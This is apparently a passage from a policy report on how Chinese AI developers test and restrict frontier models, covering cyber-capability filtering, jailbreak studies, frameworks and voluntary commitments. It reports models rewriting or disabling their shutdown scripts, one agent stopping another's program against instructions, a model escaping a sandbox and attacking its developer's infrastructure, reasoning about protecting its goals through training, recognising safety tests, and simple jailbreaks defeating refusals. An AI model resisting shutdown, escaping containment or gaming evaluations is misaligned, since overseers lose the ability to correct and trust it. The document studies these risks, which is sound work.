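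Revenue is a simpler explanation for the pattern. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max through its own cloud at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and also offers it in its apps. If the weights were open, other cloud companies could host the model and charge less. Alibaba also has large costs to recover. It has promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI over three years and has sold new shares to help pay for it, according to now財經's *阿里推新千問AI模型 降訓練和推理成本*.

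Competition could explain the exception. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max about two and a half weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and claimed it narrowly beat K3 on important benchmarks. Giving away the weights would have helped Alibaba win back developers from a domestic rival. Alibaba also continued to publish smaller models such as Qwen3.8-Flash, in keeping with its strategy of attracting future cloud customers.

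## Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot and MiniMax, two start-ups that compete with Alibaba, announced in late 2026 that they had tested their newest models for hacking ability and then weakened that ability in the public versions. Moonshot reported its model's scores with and without the change. MiniMax described more alarming results for M4, including attacks on its own infrastructure, and delayed releasing the weights. Outsiders can check only some of what MiniMax said. Most of the public evidence about the third start-up, Z.ai, comes from other organisations' tests.

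### Z.ai's GLM-5 models

Z.ai signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but CAISI noted that the company had reported no safety results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. The outside tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came too late to affect its launch.

Z.ai may have tested more than it published. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking longer than other open models in CAISI's tests. Models don't usually become hard to hijack by accident, and a developer that trains for resistance needs some way to measure it, so Z.ai probably had internal results on agent security. There is less reason to assume it tested the model's hacking ability, which can improve simply because the model gets better at coding.

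In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions in training will shape later models, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers want. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Three months later Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the new model's ability to carry out such attacks, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot made the announcement before it published the weights.

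Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from its model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. The company aimed to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while keeping its general coding skills.

Moonshot then measured the effect of the restrictions with an internal test in which the model had to find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, and a version without the restrictions scored 90.5 per cent. The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a similar comparison would show whether Alibaba's filtering of Qwen4-Max worked.

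The effect was modest. On a test with 200 tasks, those scores would mean 162 successes for the released model and 181 for the unrestricted version. The released model would fail twice as often but still succeed four times out of five. An attacker can also try again after a failure. If failures were random, a second attempt would raise the released model's success rate to about 96 per cent, against 99 per cent for the unrestricted version. Some tasks are too hard for a model however often it tries, so the gap would probably close more slowly.

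K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's test, so the filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability between the two Kimi models but did not stop it. General coding skill probably made up for much of the missing data, which is a reason to doubt that Alibaba's filtering removed Qwen4-Max's offensive abilities.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would advance the absolute limit of cyber capability. How much this promise requires depends on what Moonshot meant by the limit. If it meant the best model of any kind, closed American models were already well ahead, and Moonshot could keep the promise without weakening its model. If it meant the best open-weight model, Moonshot's model has to be compared with GLM-5.3, and an internal score can't show which is more capable unless Moonshot gave both models the same test.

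Moonshot also argued that open weights can improve security because they let more organisations check their own software. That is a fair point, but it means the filtering hinders defenders too, because a hospital looking for security flaws in its own systems needs many of the same skills as an attacker.

Refusals offer little extra protection. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the safety organisation FAR.AI found that the model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A simple, reusable jailbreak raised this to as much as 99.4 per cent. The result supports Moonshot's decision to limit the model's underlying ability, but it also makes any risks not covered by the data filtering more important. The filtering Moonshot described was for cybersecurity, so refusals may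 be the main barrier to chemical and biological misuse.

Chinese law might soon give companies another reason to weaken their models. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, according to InternetUA. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. The government was worried about attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core state systems. If officials treated posting weights online as an export, the rules could affect every Chinese developer of open models. But unless Moonshot had advance warning, the proposal can't easily explain its filtering, because the company must have chosen its training data well before the proposal came out.

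### What MiniMax found in M4

MiniMax launched M4 in early December 2026. According to the company's launch post, M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and leads Chinese and open models on most of the tasks MiniMax tested. Those tasks include coding, chip design and "RSI", which usually stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The post presents M4's skill at RSI as a strength.

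MiniMax also reported seeing dangerous abilities in benchmark tests and during reinforcement learning, according to the *Global Times* article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The company's M4 model broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely usable open-source software.

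The most serious result was an attack that combined several flaws. M4 could escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running a model so that its actions can't affect anything else. It could also gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax responded by strengthening its internal defences.

Ma's account doesn't make clear whether anyone had told M4 to break out. If testers asked it to, the escape shows a dangerous ability, much like the simulated network attack that British and American testers gave Kimi K3. If M4 broke out during training because that helped it complete an unrelated task, MiniMax had also briefly lost control of its model. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the account mentions reinforcement learning, and a model in training tries many things that nobody asked for.

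The scale of M4's training adds to the concern. MiniMax ran about a million sandboxes and used 20 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If a model tried to escape from one in every 100,000 sandboxes, it would make about ten attempts. A developer could easily miss behaviour this rare in an ordinary safety test with a few hundred tasks.

### The cryptography results

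The best-documented evidence of these abilities comes from *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, a report that MiniMax published on 20 November, two weeks before M4's launch. It describes attacks by an unreleased model called MIM. Cryptanalysis means looking for weaknesses in the design of a cipher or similar scheme. MIM also found bugs in the code that implements such schemes.

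MiniMax used CryptanalysisBench, a test that researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions built from entries to four NIST competitions. These competitions choose new cryptographic standards, and most entries lose. MIM broke several of the 135 schemes in one part of the benchmark, all of which had gone through public review without anyone finding a practical attack.

| Scheme | Purpose | What MIM did | Running time of the attack |
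|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Hashing | Produced collisions, where earlier attacks had been theoretical | 0.045 seconds |
| Blender-256 | Hashing | Produced collisions in the full design | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds |
| LOCKER | Post-quantum encryption | Recovered the shared secret | 2 seconds |
| ROLLO-I-128 | Post-quantum encryption | Worked out an equivalent secret key from the public key | About 6 seconds |
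| DRS | Post-quantum signatures | Forged signatures by exploiting a bug in the official code | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which could let someone swap a harmless file for a harmful one unnoticed. Post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand future quantum computers. MIM's attack on LOCKER required solving a large system of equations, and the model found a way to shrink the system's matrix from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

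These running times cover only the finished attacks, not the work of discovering them. The successes also don't show how often MIM failed on the other schemes. MiniMax described the work as automated, while TechNode wrote in *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) that the model "helped discover" the attacks, which leaves more room for human involvement.

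The results do not immediately threaten banks or messaging apps. MiniMax stressed that MIM had broken competition and research designs, not mainstream standards such as AES, RSA or SHA-256, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). Some of these designs may have survived because few people had tried hard to break them. But MIM also solved 55 previously unsolved problems in a 94-problem public challenge based on the McEliece cipher. Neglect is a less likely explanation there, because the organisers of a public challenge invite people to attack it.

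The coding errors MIM found may matter more for ordinary security. It found more than a dozen unreported bugs in the official code for NIST candidates. In DRS, a programmer had typed one ampersand instead of two, which let MIM bypass the check for genuine signatures. Everyday software contains similar mistakes, and a model that can find them in obscure cryptographic code can probably find them there too.

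It is unclear how MIM and M4 are related. MiniMax's head of AI safety said that "an M4 model" had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). CoinLab treats MIM as a separate model. The timing and the similar results suggest that MIM was an early or unrestricted version of M4, or a closely related model.

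### M4's restricted release

MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version. It plans to offer them separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions", in Ma's words. CoinLab says the restricted abilities are for cyberattacks and calls the version that includes them a "cyber edition".

From launch, anyone could use the public version of M4 through MiniMax's API and coding product, but could not download its weights. MiniMax said it would release them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI links the delay to worries about encryption. The two accounts are compatible, since the encryption results could have prompted the extra evaluations.

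Launching the service before releasing the weights makes sense because MiniMax can block dangerous requests to its API while testing continues. It also means MiniMax must complete the evaluations before publishing the weights, but not before letting the public use M4. TechNode does not name the outside evaluators or describe a result that would make MiniMax withhold the weights.

How much the restrictions help will depend heavily on how MiniMax made them. Server filters and refusal training would give little protection once the weights were public, but a change to the model's underlying skills would be harder to undo. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 domains before merging them, so it might be able to leave some hacking skill out of the public version, but there is no public evidence that it did. Moonshot's experience suggests that even changing the training data may leave most of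 the ability in place.

Limiting the full version to domestic institutions could reflect rivalry with the United States, since a tool that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is valuable to any government. But it would also fit China's proposed export controls, and a company may find it easier to vet customers in its own country. CAISI and UK AISI would presumably not qualify for the full version, although they could test the public one.

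### What outsiders can check

MIM's attacks are the easiest part to verify. MiniMax published papers and code for them, as TechNode reported in November, so a cryptographer can, without trusting MiniMax or its model, run an attack and see whether it recovers the secret. That would show whether the attack works, but not how much of it the model found by itself. MIM has no public weights or API, and qualified researchers must request access by email, according to CoinLab.

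Outsiders can also test the public version of M4 for hacking ability. If it did badly on tasks that GLM-5.3 can solve, the restrictions would look effective. But outsiders can't measure how much ability MiniMax removed, because they would need to give the same tasks to the full version. Moonshot's two scores are also internal, but they show how large the company thinks the reduction was. Ma's account of M4 includes no comparable figure.

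Outsiders can only partly check the claims about flaws in open-source software. Maintainers could confirm a flaw once MiniMax reported it, and a public list of fixes would let others count the flaws. The sandbox escape, the attacks on MiniMax's infrastructure and the hardening that followed are almost impossible to check from outside. A company could exaggerate such results to make its model look powerful, and MiniMax has an incentive to impress its shareholders. But admitting that a model successfully attacked the company's own systems is also embarrassing, and the published cryptography makes the rest of the account more believable.

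### Models that recognise tests

Test recognition is a further problem for safety scores from all three companies. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that Chinese models had become much better at recognising when they were being tested, and were approaching American models in this respect (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). Accounts differ on whether the models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that they did, while Chow describes this only as a possibility.

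If it does happen, a published score may not predict what a model will do in ordinary use. A high refusal rate becomes less reassuring because the model might refuse in tests and comply elsewhere, and so does a low hacking score, because the model might not have tried its best. This could apply to Moonshot's figure of 81 per cent, although a model deliberately hiding its ability would probably have scored much lower. Evidence that a model *can* do something dangerous is more reliable, because a model couldn't fake a working attack on a cipher.

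## Voluntary commitments and the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

By February 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax had signed voluntary promises to test their models before release. Z.ai and MiniMax had also signed an international version, which committed them to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Moonshot signed neither. China's broadest published tests for severe risks that year came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It tested models that other organisations had already built and released.

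### Two sets of promises

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

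In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud arm. The table compares the two texts as they appear in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the titles *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

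| Subject | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Red-team for "severe and novel threats" | Red-team before every release or update. Give priority to reasoning, decision-making and fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk would be intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
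| Crossing a threshold | Follow a process set in advance. Do not develop or deploy the model if the risk stays too high | Have a process for identifying and reducing risks, with no promise to stop |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, then report on progress | Disclose safety measures, the model's abilities and limits, and potential risks, with no deadline |
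| Open models | No specific clause | Take "appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese text's testing clause doesn't mention severe threats, so Singer was generous in reading both texts as promises to red-team for them. A company could satisfy the Chinese clause by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal advice. But the clause does explicitly cover updates, which matters for developers that replace their models several times a year.

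The bigger difference is in the thresholds. Suppose a company finds that its new model can plan an attack on a city's water supply. A Seoul signatory should already have decided whether that is intolerable, and has promised not to release the model if it can't reduce the risk. A company that signed only the Chinese text needs some process for handling the risk, but can still release the model.

Singer suggested that Chinese officials may have found red lines too restrictive. The government wanted AI to boost the economy and was trying to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. If Singer is right, the weaker wording had a domestic economic motive and did not depend on a race with the United States.

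Neither text is legally binding. Singer thought the ministry's backing gave the Chinese promises extra weight, because an earlier pledge by the same alliance had foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. No binding rules on dangerous capabilities have followed yet, and the 2025 national standard does not cover them.

### The 2025 update

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research institute behind the Chinese commitments, presented an updated version with several partners in Shanghai in July 2025. The first five commitments stayed the same, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The sixth became a commitment to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk scenarios. It didn't define those scenarios, and it no longer mentioned agents or robots. A new seventh commitment covered international cooperation.

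Accounts conflict on whether DeepSeek took part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the company as conspicuously absent from this second round. But Concordia AI reported that a new website showed five additional signatories (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) alongside the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The text, which the Chinese security site Secrss reposted, is written on behalf of the members of a research network and doesn't list companies. DeepSeek may be missing only because nobody asked the original companies to sign again, so its absence is weak evidence of a change of mind. Moonshot's absence is clearer, since it was in neither group of signatories.

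### Did the companies keep their promises?

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because they had a deadline. Some months after the deadline, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance among the other signatories was patchy.

Z.ai came closer in November 2026, 21 months late, when it published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework calls for developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, but it addresses developers in general and recommends a "holistic judgment" over a separate test for each factor. An outsider would struggle to tell whether Z.ai had followed the advice with a particular model. The framework is better than nothing, but it is not quite the company policy that Z.ai promised in Seoul.

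MiniMax's decision to delay releasing M4's weights is consistent with the aims of the Seoul commitments, but it applies to only one model and is not a standing policy.

The Chinese commitments are so general that they would be hard to break. DeepSeek released R1 weeks after signing, and Alibaba released Qwen3 a few months later. Neither model's technical report discussed misuse, but this doesn't prove a breach, because the commitments let companies disclose risks in a service agreement instead. CAICT collected 43 examples of signatories carrying out their commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to reveal much about any one company.

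Moonshot, which had made no commitments, later published Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores with and without the model's restrictions. Alibaba disclosed less about the effect of its own filtering, so a signature is a poor guide to a company's later openness.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers, in July 2025. It has no connection with the government's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework. The guide reflects the "45-degree law" of the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, which is the idea that safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a diagonal line on a graph.

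The framework has six stages, from identifying risks to governing them. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

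To assign a zone, developers have to consider the model's abilities, the deployment environment (where and under what controls people use the model), and the threat source (who or what might cause harm). A model that is good at finding software flaws might be in the green zone when a bank's security team uses it and in the yellow zone as a public chatbot.

Version 2.0 sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek has since drawn on it for its own policy. In the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on identity checks for users, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers use the model. Tse and colleagues point out that all three depend on the developer controlling access, which it gives up by publishing the weights. They therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. They also add a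 fourth factor, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know which zone its model, the invented Cormorant, falls in for cyberattacks. It sets the yellow line at completing 5 of 20 simulated attacks on company networks, though the framework does not prescribe these figures. Cormorant completes only 2, mostly because it refuses to try, so it seems to be in the green zone.

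The developer then retrains a copy of Cormorant to stop refusing, as Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models. The copy completes 8 attacks. If the developer only sells access through its own servers, it can count its filters and identity checks as protection, and may keep the risk low. If it wants to publish the weights, it has to judge Cormorant by the copy's score of 8, because one skilled team could make the same change and post the result online for people with no skill to download.

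Cormorant is therefore in the yellow zone as an open-weight model. The developer could give it to approved researchers first, or offer it only as a service while deciding whether to release the weights. The developer could also try to lower the risk by training a new version without data on attacks. If a retrained copy of the new version completes only 3, Cormorant returns to the green zone and the developer can publish it.

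A few months later the developer builds software that lets Cormorant use hacking tools and work for longer. The framework calls for a new test after a change like this, and this time Cormorant completes 9, which puts it back in the yellow zone. But the weights are already public. The developer can warn the companies that host copies and the people who defend networks, but it can't withdraw the model. A model's zone can also change while the model stays the same, for example if companies get much faster at fixing their software.

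### Problems with applying the framework to open weights

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as a real example of a staged release. Z.ai first let approved security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

A staged release gives testers time to find problems and defenders time to prepare, but GLM-5.3's release still ended with public weights. By the framework's logic, a full release is right only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for copies without safeguards. Outside testers later found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking and its safeguards easy to bypass. Z.ai may have had reasons to think the risk acceptable anyway, but the example shows how much the framework leaves to the developer's judgement.

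Using closed models as the baseline is also a problem. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that are better than the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. Chinese developers trail the American leaders by months, so some could use this recommendation to justify lighter testing. But the leading American models come with filters against misuse, so a fairer baseline would be what an attacker can already do with available tools, including older open-weight models.

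Their framework also leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. This is debatable, because a developer may never learn that something has gone wrong with a downloaded copy.

Tse and colleagues give reasons to prefer the approach to safeguards that Moonshot and Alibaba took with their newest models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. It works less well when a user supplies the missing information or the model can look it up.

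### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 models

The laboratory applied its framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which evaluated 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), and the other ten were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. None were from Z.ai, Moonshot or MiniMax.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
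|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge, and how often models refused to share it | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
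| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while developing AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
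| Collusion | Working with other AI agents to commit fraud | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line. In its overall findings, the laboratory identified the yellow-zone models only by type. Three of the 18 models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o4-mini, were dedicated reasoning models. Another five, including two from Alibaba, could either reason before answering or reply directly. The self-replication and deception results may therefore concern Chinese models, Western ones or both.

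A yellow result means that the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control access more tightly, not that the model has caused harm or is about to. This advice came too late for the eight Chinese models, which all had open weights already.

The biological and chemical result is even less definite. The laboratory said only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that a firmer conclusion would need a detailed study of how an attacker might use them. Its knowledge tests also counted refusals, so the scores reflect both a model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse.

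The cyber result soon went out of date. Researchers from the laboratory and two other institutions built a more realistic hacking test, PACEbench, and found that none of seven leading models could get past real defences such as web application firewalls. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, added 17 harder scenarios. Five months later, Kimi K3 completed the British and American testers' simulated network attack once, with no active defenders. The laboratory had partly anticipated this in 2025, when it warned that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

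These tests are much closer to dangerous-capability evaluations than anything DeepSeek or Alibaba had published by then. But a state-backed laboratory ran them on other developers' finished models, so they provide no evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba had done similar work. The laboratory also had no say in whether either company released its model weights.

By the middle of 2025 a Chinese institution had the staff and methods to test for severe risks, and it had built partly on Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This weakens the excuse that Chinese developers lacked the means to test. A small start-up might still have struggled to afford such tests, but it's hard to believe that Alibaba could not have run them.

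### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, has run voluntary safety tests since 2024. In July 2025 it tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI.

AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that non-experts got a model to write working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. It also reports that the models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced jailbreaks and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT checked whether the code worked, so it measured the models' ability as well as their refusals. Few Chinese developers had done this publicly.

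However, CAICT published most of the results without the models' names. A business choosing a coding model can't tell which two are high risk, a journalist can't ask their developers what went wrong, and outsiders can't check whether the next versions are safer. At least five of the 11 medium- or high-risk models must have been Alibaba's Qwen models, because only six of the 15 models tested came from DeepSeek and Z.ai. But this is weak evidence of how Alibaba compares with the other developers, since it had the most models in the test.

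Companies may cooperate only if their models stay anonymous, because they have little reason to volunteer for a test that could embarrass them. But these models all had open weights, so CAICT could have tested them without permission. It has also occasionally named a model, as when it and the financial technology company Ant Group reported that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories of content.

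In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this list, according to AI Safety in China, and it was unclear when the rest would follow. CAICT may not have considered the remaining tests urgent, since a few months earlier it had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term.

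### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CAICT presented the 2025 commitments in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network whose members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association launched in Paris in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, but Singer and colleagues found that it does not test models itself. It mainly represents China in international discussions of AI safety and leaves any testing to its members. AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025, although an official from the state planning agency had confirmed that the government supported it. Some observers had expected a more powerful body after Communist Party leaders called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024.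 Singer and colleagues thought the looser structure let the government join the international debate without imposing binding safety requirements that might make Chinese developers less competitive.

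## DeepSeek's 2026 models and its risk management policy

DeepSeek published its first safety framework on 3 December 2026. It requires extra analysis and internal approval before DeepSeek releases the weights of a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model in a dangerous area. Earlier that year, outside testers had found that DeepSeek's safeguards failed under attack and that its models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. The policy goes much further than DeepSeek's earlier promises, but the strictness of its checks depends on what competitors have released, so a model can become easier to release without becoming safer.

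### FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro

FAR.AI tested the first version of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model of 2026, and published the results on 11 May. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Stress Test* reported that its safeguards failed 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area under three kinds of jailbreak.

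None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning, and the slowest took about two and a half hours. One was a jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that someone had already posted on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Trying a published jailbreak on a new model takes almost no effort. DeepSeek either had not tried this one before the release or had seen the jailbreak work and released the model anyway.

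FAR.AI did not say how many requests it used, but failure rates this close to 100 per cent make the result hard to doubt. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That makes misuse more worrying, although FAR.AI did not report checking whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

The attacks went through DeepSeek's official API. In the *Nature* evaluation of R1, DeepSeek's filters limited unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3 per cent. By May 2026, those filters either did not cover the API or could not stop these attacks.

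### Concordia AI's assessment of the August version

DeepSeek released an updated version, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). It also commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared in late November, more than three months after anyone could download the model.

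According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and did not review, change or veto the findings. The evaluator co-wrote the Shanghai framework that DeepSeek's policy draws on, but some of the results are embarrassing for DeepSeek, which suggests that the evaluator was free to publish what it found.

The assessment compared V4 Pro 0813 with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

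| Area | What the assessment found about V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory problems and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest model tested |
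| Harmful manipulation | Worse at covert manipulation than the April version. Avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Unlike DeepSeek's own evaluation of R1, the assessment measured abilities as well as refusals and covered loss of control.

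The model's safeguards were weaker than this ranking might suggest. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, Concordia AI's term for safeguards outside the model, improved resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks. With guardrails, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but someone who runs the downloaded weights without guardrails gets a much less safe system.

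### Interference with shutdown

In the shutdown test, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases when it had no guardrails and in 12 per cent when it did. Guardrails may block an action without changing the model's tendency to attempt it, so the higher figure is the better guide to how downloaded copies might behave.

Concordia AI urged caution because the model often recognised this kind of benchmark as a test. The true rate could be higher, or lower if the model treated the script as an obstacle in a puzzle and would leave a real script alone. The immediate danger is limited because the model was not very good at copying itself or acting covertly, but a more capable later model with the same tendency would be harder to contain.

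A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found something similar in a smaller model. The Beijing organisation, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

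The 39 and 40 per cent figures come from different models and different tests, so their similarity is not a replication. Fangcun also used DeepSeek's public API, where the company can apply its own safeguards, so its result isn't directly comparable with the one for V4 Pro, which was tested without them. Fangcun's more useful finding is how much the instructions mattered. The fall to 2 per cent suggests that V4.1 Flash was mostly trying to finish its task and did not have a firm aim of staying switched on. A business could easily add the instruction, but it would need to know that the instruction was necessary.

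Instructions did not always help. In one long task, V4.1 Flash stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun, which received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, also found improvements over earlier V4 models, including in scenarios involving blackmail or dangerous tools. It too warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests. Many people were already using V4.1 Flash by then. In the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models.

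### What the policy covers

The public document, a 12-page summary of an internal policy, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that for each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. On these questions, the shutdown results showed that V4 Pro had limited ability to escape control but a clear tendency to resist shutdown, and that its guardrails reduced the problem without solving it.

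At DeepSeek, a model approved for the website and API needs separate approval before its weights are released for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. MiniMax had separated the two decisions for M4 that same week, but DeepSeek has made this a standing rule.

According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek must test a model in all four areas without its service-level safeguards before releasing any weights. DeepSeek published a comparison of R1 with and without these safeguards only months after the release, when it could no longer recall the weights.

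The test may still miss some of the danger, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The open-weight framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI recommends testing a retrained copy, but none of the press accounts of the policy mention such a test.

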